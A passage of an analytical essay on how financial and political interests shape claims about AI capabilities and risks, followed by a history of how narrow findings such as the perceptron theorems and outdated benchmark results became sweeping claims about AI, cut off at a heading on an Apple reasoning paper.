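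## Economic interests of companies, critics and researchers

People on every side of the debate gain money, votes or attention from what others believe about AI. A financial stake in a claim about AI is easier to document than a wish to stay in good standing with colleagues, because companies and political campaigns have to publish some of their accounts.

### Who gains from which claim

Developers and investors gain when people think AI is highly capable. In a note on Anthropic's planned share offering, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) rated the durability of the company's competitive advantage at 9.0. PitchBook thought the main advantage was Anthropic's coding product, but it also cited a programming benchmark on which the company's model scored 69.2% and OpenAI's scored 58.6%. Benchmark scores can therefore affect how investors value a company, and each company has a reason to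 welcome news that the other's model has failed.

Firms that sell remedies for failing AI projects also gain from reports of failure. For example, an MIT project produced the widely shared claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The project was also developing technology for the kind of AI agents its report recommended.

Commentators gain attention by criticising AI and by warning of its dangers. Kumar and colleagues write that intellectuals who criticise AI are rewarded "mostly in attention and clout" for telling audiences what they want to hear. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and Johnston reports that his posts about it had 173 million views within weeks.

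Some economic interests can favor either a high or a low estimate of what AI can do. Translators and copy editors gain if clients doubt that AI can replace them. But the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 wanted limits on AI because they thought studios would use it in their place, and their case for limits is weaker if AI writes badly. In a report on the AI backlash, which the Miami Herald reprinted, The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The newspaper has a reason to think badly of both companies, but not necessarily to think their chatbots are weak, because a chatbot that can replace a newspaper harms it more than one that can't.

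Researchers depend on their funders. Fortune (2025) describes how Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funds technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers with such grants have a reason to consider the problem serious, while those paid by companies that sell AI systems have a reason to consider it manageable.

### Weighing an interested witness

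Suppose a company would announce a success 90% of the time if the success were real. If a false announcement would do it no harm, it might also announce a success 60% of the time when there was none. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. If a false announcement would harm the company, and it would risk one only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio for the same announcement would be 9 to 1.

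| Belief before the announcement | After it, if false claims are cheap (1.5 to 1) | After it, if false claims are costly (9 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

The company's wish to be believed is the same in both columns, but the columns differ in how often the company would make the claim if it were false. The same applies to a critic who reports a model's failure.

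A company's silence is also evidence about whether it has had a success. A company that boasts freely stays silent 10% of the time when it has a success and 40% of the time when it does not. Its silence is therefore four times as likely without a success as with one, which makes it stronger evidence than an announcement would have been. These figures apply only if the company has no other reason to stay silent, such as keeping a method from its competitors.

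An executive's post on social media usually belongs in the middle column of the table, because few people face consequences for an optimistic post. Some public statements deserve even less weight. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) complains about claims by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the model GPT-6 Astra had brought in the age of AGI. People do not agree on what AGI is, so nobody could show that either man was wrong, and both would have a reason to make the claim whatever the model could do.

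A securities filing belongs nearer the last column. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the kind of document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. Its cover states, as usual, that the regulator has not judged its accuracy, so the pressure to be truthful comes mainly from the buyers, who can sue the company over an important false statement without proving that it lied on purpose.

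*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) describes two figures from the filing: Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. With a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, a reader who had given the first figure an even chance should now be 90% confident in it.

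That confidence applies only to what Anthropic stated. Montoro points out that the company does not define what counts as a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not say what share of Claude's code is used without human reworking. The threat of lawsuits discourages a company from inventing a number, but the company can still choose the unit that gives the most impressive number. Writing 45 times as much code also does not mean doing 45 times as much useful work, since one program can be much longer than another and do the same job. Anthropic describes its engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude, so they have not handed over 90% of the engineering.

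The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the same percentage before. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, as The Information recalled when the six months were up. His forecast covered the whole world, and he faced no legal penalty if it was wrong. The filing describes one company, a year after the forecast's deadline. Enthusiasts who cite the filing to show that Amodei was right confuse the two claims, as do sceptics who dismiss the filing because of his forecast.

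Private remarks are harder to weigh. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and mentioned inside information. Someone talking to a friend has less reason to advertise than an executive does, but may have absorbed their colleagues' optimism. Patel said that people who believe this should publish their evidence, which would mean others didn't have to guess at their motives.

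### Are warnings of danger marketing?

Some critics think that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Monroe says that talk of AGI and talk of machines killing humanity go "hand in glove", and that "boosters and doomers" are often the same people. Three days after confidentially filing for its share offering, Anthropic published a paper on AI systems that build their successors. Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* treats the timing as strategic and argues that Anthropic's paper advertised Claude's abilities to investors while appearing to warn of danger.

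The filing itself provides a better argument for this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making "closing the loop" the company's core business plan, meaning that each version of Claude helps to build the next. Many people concerned about AI risk fear this process because humans might lose control of systems that improve themselves. The company therefore warns about the same ability that its prospectus presents as a source of profit. Large companies might also gain if warnings led to rules that only they could afford to follow. The attacks Johnston collected include the charge that safety advocates want to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

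Companies' warnings about AI have also exposed them to lawsuits. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

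Anthropic also seems to have said less about the danger to investors. La Nación's *Anthropic advierte en su formulario de salida a la Bolsa* (2026) put the company's warning of "existential risks to humanity" in its headline. But Mowshowitz, who takes those risks very seriously, found only a brief mention of them in the full filing and thought the company was playing them down to look like a normal business. If talk of extinction attracted investors, the company would have had reason to emphasize it in the prospectus. Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity.

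Individual employees have also given up money. According to the press accounts summarised in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Goertzel, himself an AGI researcher, argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined the AI companies and that the network stage-managed his resignation, but he thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

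None of this evidence establishes the companies' motives. A company can be sued over its own advertising campaign, so the lawsuits do not show what executives expected when they gave their warnings. The timing of the paper is weak evidence too. A company that publishes something alarming about once a month has roughly a one-in-five chance of doing so within three days of any given date. An executive may also both believe a warning and notice that it helps sales.

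Some versions of the marketing theory cannot be disproved by anything a company does, because they treat a loud warning as advertising and a quiet one as concealment. According to The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip* (2026), reasonable suspicion becomes a conspiracy theory when people reinterpret contrary evidence in this way, as further proof of the plot. The article gives examples from both sides of the debate, including the belief that companies are building AI to make citizens dependent on a state income and President Trump's description of warnings about rogue AI as a "hoax".

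Whatever the companies' motives, whether AI is dangerous is a separate question.

### Political spending

Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections. They did so mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two networks:

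| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a candidate in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave $25 million each. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

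Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary in June even though his supporters in the AI world spent nearly twice as much as his opponents there. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for either network. In November, the candidate Leading the Future had backed with the most money in a competitive general election race also lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

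The safety side had other funds too. Hashim and Irwin report that one new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and another, Guardrails Alliance, announced $1.65 million in donations. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has long worked on AI safety.

Voters can't always find out who is paying for an advertisement. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Voters who don't know who the sponsor is can't judge how likely it would be to make the same claim if the claim were false.

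Political donations, however large, show what donors want from government but not what they believe AI can do. A donor may oppose regulation because they think AI is too weak to need it or because they think it is too valuable to slow down.

### Organised campaigns

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen and Horowitz's firm or to political groups such as Leading the Future.

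Johnston also found busy accounts with no known industry ties, including some on the left that dismiss safety fears as industry hype. Because he searched for posts that promoted the attacks, his collection cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with a financial interest. The sudden increase does not prove coordination, since thousands of strangers will comment on the same news in the same week. The ties he traced between accounts and organisations are stronger evidence than the timing.

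The government also had reasons to want the warnings to be false. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown in AI would bring down the stock market.

Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. According to Fortune, much of what White House adviser David Sacks called "propaganda money" comes from effective altruists, some of them technology billionaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering near San Francisco where campaigners discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI wiping out humanity. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the leaders of the Center for AI Safety,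 a research and lobbying group, joined talks about founding Humans First, a conservative campaign against AI. An organiser in those talks found the leaders' warnings compelling, though exaggerated.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, describes such links as a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown required by government. Shared donors and staff make coordination easier, but an outsider would also expect them among people who sincerely hold the same unusual belief. The same is true of the investors and officials in Johnston's account.

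Some critics attack the people who test AI. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own, including things that could be dangerous. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, that Anthropic favours METR as an evaluator and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from the US government. A close relationship with Anthropic is a fair reason to look carefully at METR's results for Anthropic's models, but the chief executive's views on immigration have no obvious bearing on whether a model completed a task.

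### Whether funding predicts findings

Few studies appear to have directly measured whether a researcher's funder or employer predicts their findings or forecasts about AI. Campaign accounts show who pays, and anecdotes show people agreeing with their employers or defying them, but neither shows how large any effect is.

Medicine has better data on how funding affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies sponsored by the makers of a drug or device were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies with other funding. This makes a similar effect in AI plausible, but the figure can't be applied directly, because outsiders can often rerun a test of a public AI model in a few days, whereas repeating a drug trial may take years.

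Employees of AI companies do not always want what their employers want. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's employees. Johnston mentions more than 1,000 employees of AI companies who endorsed "pacing" the development of the most advanced systems. They argued for a policy that could cost them money, which suggests that they were sincere. However, their case also assumes that the systems are very powerful, a belief that fits their employers' interests.

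Even a strong correlation between employer and opinion would be hard to interpret. According to Forlini, many effective altruists went to work at AI companies because they already believed AI could do great good or great harm. Their belief did not come from being paid, although pay may have made it harder to abandon. Researchers could ask the same people for forecasts before and after they change jobs. They could also compare the scores companies publish for their own models with the scores outsiders obtain for those models on the same tests, under the same conditions. If the companies' scores were consistently four points higher, readers could subtract about four points from the next score a company published.

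## How narrow findings about AI's limits become general claims

Readers who allow for a researcher's funding can still be misled if a finding reaches them without its conditions. Typically, someone shows that certain systems fail at a certain task. Others repeat this as a claim about AI in general, and supporters and opponents then argue over the general claim, which nobody has tested. Claims of success are overgeneralized in the same way.

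### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme. The invitation came through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's promises with its results.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 chess programs still played badly, and one that Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in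 about AD 300.

From this record Dreyfus drew a much broader conclusion. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and judged how far digital computers could go in each:

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | Slight |
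| Everyday, non-formal activity | Translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns, riddles | None |

Hubert Dreyfus argued that people can keep countless facts at the edge of awareness without listing them. Someone betting on a horse, for example, may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would either have to check every such possibility, which would never end, or leave some out and sometimes miss what mattered. He saw a similar problem in chess, because whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, and judging the position depends on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that "the boundary is near", though only for digital computers, and left open what other kinds of machines might do.

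Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus had also judged all digital computers by the small machines of their first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. Much of his evidence was old, including a chess story from 1960.

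Papert arranged a game at MIT in 1967 between Dreyfus and a newer program by Richard Greenblatt, which beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the moves under Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. The remark alone may well have been true in 1965. But he had also used the programs' poor play as evidence of a limit that no digital computer could pass, and the defeat counted against that argument. Still, it was only one game, and Papert considered Dreyfus a weak player.

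The public version of the dispute was cruder than anything Dreyfus had written. According to Papert, the New Yorker and other magazines gleefully retold the story of a program losing to a ten-year-old as proof that AI was futile, although the program still had known errors at the time. He also complained that many people praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions and did not care how he had reached them. Papert had his own reason to dislike those conclusions, because Dreyfus had compared AI research to alchemy.

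Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of 1965 has held up much better than his theory of what digital computers could never achieve. Simon's deadline passed without a machine champion, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, until 1997. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could reduce language or pattern recognition to explicit rules, and noted that people learn such skills from examples. Progress in both eventually came from programs that learn from examples. But those programs run on digital computers, and they now translate natural languages and recognise distorted images, which he had thought digital computers could not do.

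### What Minsky and Papert proved

A year after his reply to the philosopher Dreyfus, Papert co-wrote a book that many readers took as proof that neural networks as a whole were hopeless, although its theorems covered only one simple type. Neural networks are programs made of connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The rival approach, symbolic AI, manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Dreyfus and his brother later described the symbolic school as taking problem solving for its model of intelligence and relying on logic, while the network school started from learning and relied on statistics.

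The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Expectations for it were as wild as those for chess. In a passage the Open University reproduces, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Marvin Minsky and Papert worked out what perceptrons can compute in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest case is a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies one input by a weight *a* and the other by a weight *b*, and adds the results. If the total is greater than a threshold *t*, it outputs 1, and otherwise 0. Training the unit means finding values of *a*, *b* and *t* that give the right answers. Suppose it has to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Each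 pair of inputs then imposes a condition:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. But the last row requires that *a* + *b* not be greater than *t*. No values satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

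Adding a layer lets the network compute XOR. In this layer, unit P outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is greater than 0.5, and unit Q outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1.5. The output unit responds when P minus Q is greater than 0.5. This happens only when P is on and Q is off, which means exactly one input is 1.

The perceptrons in the book were more powerful than this single unit. They had a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in an image, and an output unit that learned how much weight to give each detector. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. XOR is the same problem with two points. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) notes that a small perceptron easily distinguishes triangles from squares, but only a very large network can learn whether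 an image shows one connected object or several. It adds that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favour.

### How the theorems became a verdict on neural networks

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered only networks with one layer of learning connections and detectors of limited reach. But the public and research funders took them to cover all neural networks, according to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, an online textbook chapter. The chapter describes a slump from about 1969 to 1982, when conferences rejected papers on neural networks and graduate students were actively discouraged from working on them.

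Minsky and Papert were partly responsible for the misreading. They knew that networks with several layers could overcome many of the limits, but doubted that anyone could train them. In their book, they gave an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and called for research to confirm or reject it. They clearly labelled this as an informed guess, but it appeared in a book of theorems, and readers treated it as if it had been proved.

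Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research" in *Perceptrons*. He and Minsky thought that misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use were wasting money and effort. He also blamed the general reading of the book on AI researchers' desire for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, and on the pressure to promise sponsors more than the immediate product. Researchers who want a single mechanism ask whether neural networks are good or bad, but *Perceptrons* asked which tasks they were good for, and a careful answer inevitably included some failures.

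The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed participants in the United States in 1989, gives more weight to institutions. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) starts from the principle that scientists can always interpret the same evidence in more than one way. In his account, a controversy closes when one side gathers so much support that the other can no longer contest its interpretation. The winners' view then comes to seem self-evident, and the losers either accept it or carry on in isolation. He argues that the controversy over neural networks closed against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

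*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the "official interpretation" that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran attributes this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own system for allocating resources and its own structure of authority. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* reports that he quotes a navy research official on how much more money the Defense Department's research agency gave symbolic AI than the navy gave Rosenblatt. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people in the field rewrote the official history.

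Olazaran goes too far when he treats technical superiority as only ever a result of closure and never a cause of it. The four conditions for XOR contradict one another regardless of who funds the research. His account explains much better how limits proved for perceptrons were extended to all neural networks. Nobody had proved that extension, so money and authority could help make a guess look settled. The theorems remain true, but the guess was wrong, since networks with many layers now underlie the leading AI systems.

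### Old failures cited against newer systems

By 2021 neural networks dominated language research, and researchers were citing the failures of early networks as evidence against much better later ones. Bowman (2021), a language researcher at New York University, described this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Underclaiming means stating or implying that systems can do less than the evidence shows.

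His most striking example begins with a good experiment. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The additions fooled many of the best systems but not people. Later researchers ran newer systems on the same material:

| System | Year | Original test | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
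| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The scores measure how closely answers match the correct ones, up to 100. Within two years the shortfall under either attack had roughly halved. But in an award-winning 2020 paper, Tal Linzen cited the 2017 experiment to support a claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar material. He was right that a weakness remained, since XLNet still lost 20 points under the stronger attack, but readers who relied on the 2017 figures would have thought the weakness about twice as large as it was.

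Slow research has a similar effect. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the inner workings or weaknesses of language models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT. The median lag from a model's release to the analysis was nearly three years, and a similar check at another conference later that year found a median of two years. The sample is small, but anyone who reviews such literature will set the successes of the newest systems beside the failures of older ones, and the failures may make the successes hard to believe. On one test of common sense, for example, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96%.

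Some tests are designed to produce failures. Their makers ask people to write questions until a particular model gets one wrong, and keep only the questions it misses. Suppose the model answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly. A test made of the other five gives it a score of zero, and models built much like it will also do badly. The same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, because people often disagree about the right answer to questions about language. Bowman accepts that such tests help researchers understand a model's limits, but he objects when writers cite the scores without mentioning how the questions were chosen. One paper used such scores to claim that language models ignore negation, which does not follow from a set of questions selected because a model got them wrong.

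Bowman suspects that some underclaiming is strategic. Researchers who worry about biased hiring software, for example, may stress what it cannot do, hoping to discourage its use. He warns that this can easily backfire. A manager who sees the software sorting applications quickly will not believe a researcher who says it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that it discriminates against women. This prediction is plausible, but Bowman offers no measurements to support it.

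He had motives of his own, though they don't change the scores in the table. He wanted his colleagues to prepare for far more powerful and possibly catastrophic systems, which is harder if they believe that today's systems barely work. He also acknowledged funding from Apple and from the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife.

As a remedy, Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. He argued that reported failures go out of date faster because developers try to fix a model's failures in the next version while preserving its abilities. Readers needed the same information in 2025 when Apple published a paper on reasoning models and puzzles, which the next section discusses.

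### An argument about meaning that became a prediction about performance

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training a system only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the system receives only the form of language. They defined meaning, roughly, as the relation between language and something outside it. On this view, someone given only a vast library in an unknown language could learn which words tend to follow which, but would never connect any of them with a tree or a debt.

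Bowman finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some common definitions of meaning, though not all. In his example, a translation program might build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and use that model whenever it translates. By Bender and Koller's definition, it would still be working without meaning, however good the translations were. The argument therefore implies no limit on how well a system can perform tasks that take place entirely in text. Nor does it justify strong predictions about systems that also learn from images or from people's corrections, as most leading chatbots now do.

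Later papers confused the question of whether a system can learn meaning from form alone with the question of how particular systems behave. One cited Bender and Koller for the finding that models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in test data, which is a claim about particular systems and needs experiments to support it. Another cited their proof that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, and offered an improved training method as a response. That method also used only form, so if the proof is right, any improvement it produced was not in learning meaning.

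Bender and Koller were partly to blame when others cited their argument about meaning as a claim about performance. In their paper's best-known passage, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one of them, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. This is a prediction about performance, and today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly. Their success does not refute the argument about meaning, which a person can hold without expecting the octopus to fail. Kagan-Kans noticed the same confusion of meaning with performance among people who call language models mere word predictors.

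### Successes lose their conditions too

Enthusiasts stretch results in the same way. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, which Bowman considers an especially clear case of hype in a research paper. The graders had judged the translations one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole documents, the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Parity on separate sentences was a real achievement, but many readers would have taken the claim to mean that a publisher could now replace its translators.

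In 1962 Simon described a chess program that could find winning combinations "as difficult as any that have been recorded in chess history". Dreyfus pointed out that it searched only for sequences in which every move gave check, so that the opponent had few possible replies. He thought the article gave this restriction too little prominence and misleadingly implied that similar methods would produce master-level play in the rest of the game. Papert called such charges unfounded and described Simon's papers as models of self-criticism. Even if Papert was right about Simon's intentions, a program's success at finding sequences of checks is little evidence of how well it would handle ordinary positions.

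Neural network researchers later made a similar leap. A 1986 book reported that a small simulated network with an extra layer had learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. Papert observed that people who wanted to believe in networks could take this as a resurrection, while others could point to how slowly the network had learned. He accused the network's makers of using such tiny experiments to settle the largest questions about the mind. He also thought people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new methods, but the history of AI since then has favoured the enthusiasts.

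It is easy to make this mistake with benchmark scores today. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at its maximum setting, solved 80.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from open-source software projects. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that about 10% would remain if someone used an older, cheaper model with no reasoning mode, no tools and simpler instructions. Most of the steps in the estimate are interpolations, and even the measured ones change the model along with the setting, so the figure is only an illustration. But it shows how little someone who uses a free chatbot may learn from an 81% headline score. The benchmark also covers only part of a software engineer's job, fixing well-described bugs.

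### Changing the test after a machine has passed it

People also protect a broad claim by changing what counts as success. Dreyfus had written that "significant developments" in games such as chess would have to wait for a new kind of computer, but he did not define "significant". Papert argued that Greenblatt's chess program left Dreyfus with two choices. He could say that the program was not significant because it was not world champion and did not think like a person. In that case, the limit he had set for computers was above the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary competence were not deluded. Or he could admit that he had been wrong about chess, and then explain why anyone should trust the same reasoning about translation.

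Narrow findings about the limits of early AI were especially likely to become general claims. Twenty years later, Papert remarked that people count a short flight as a flight but call a little intelligence stupidity. A machine could therefore improve for years without being credited with any intelligence.

Sometimes changing the test is reasonable. Many people thought good chess required human insight. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, so they could fairly conclude that chess required less insight than they had thought. Papert made this point about checkers in 1968, crediting Arthur Samuel's program with showing that a simple procedure can match what seems to be intuition.

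A critic who decides, after a machine wins at chess, that chess does not test insight must also stop counting the machine's earlier defeats as evidence against insight. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the critic first believes that a system with insight would win a match 90% of the time and one without it 10% of the time. A defeat then counts 9 to 1 against insight and a victory 9 to 1 in its favour. After a victory, the critic decides that a system without insight would also win 90% of the time, by calculation. Both kinds of system would now win 90% of matches and lose 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 for either result, and neither is evidence about insight.

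Enthusiasts more often lower the standard for what counts as AGI. Someone who predicted that AGI would transform the economy might now apply the term to a model that writes excellent software but fails at other office tasks. That prediction doesn't carry over to the model, because it was about a system with broader abilities.

### How old the tested models are

Bowman's evidence that research lags behind the technology came only from small samples. Two large studies in 2026 measured the lag directly, though both cover evaluations of AI in general, including favourable ones.

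*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) collected 11,628 records of medical research published between January 2023 and June 2026. Where a study's title or abstract named a model, it measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication. The average gap rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only a little over half of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred.

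Randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance, were the most rigorous studies and the most out of date. The models they tested had a median age of 21 months at publication, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the trials had tested a family of models whose developer had stopped updating it. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. This suggests that the gap is not due to the time trials take, although the comparison rests on only 22 trials. Half of the trials that named a model did not identify the version, so nobody can tell exactly which system they tested.

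Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers from medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They used an index of ability that combines many benchmarks to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model. Papers were falling further behind by about four points a year. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers still relied most often on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

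The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with available full text gave the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

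Findings often start to lose their conditions in the papers themselves. About 52% of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI or language models as a class rather than the models tested, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by roughly 23% with each year of publication. Only 2% of the abstracts on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may have no way of knowing that the model tested was a small one from two years earlier with its reasoning switched off.

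Hostility to AI does not appear to explain the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. If anything, the models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The lag may still distort negative findings more because, as Bowman noted, new models usually keep their predecessors' abilities and lose some of their failures. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the reported failures a current model would repeat.

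## Three widely shared claims that spread before they were checked

Three claims about AI that spread quickly in 2025 went well beyond the work behind them. In June, people shared a paper from Apple as proof that AI models cannot reason. In August, they shared a report from an MIT project as proof that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. In October, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. The first two claims suited sceptics, and the third suited enthusiasts.

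Fast spread does not prove motivated reasoning. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. The false stories were more novel, which may be why people shared them more. All three claims about AI were surprising and had a trusted name attached, so someone with no feelings about the technology could easily have repeated them.

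### What Apple tested

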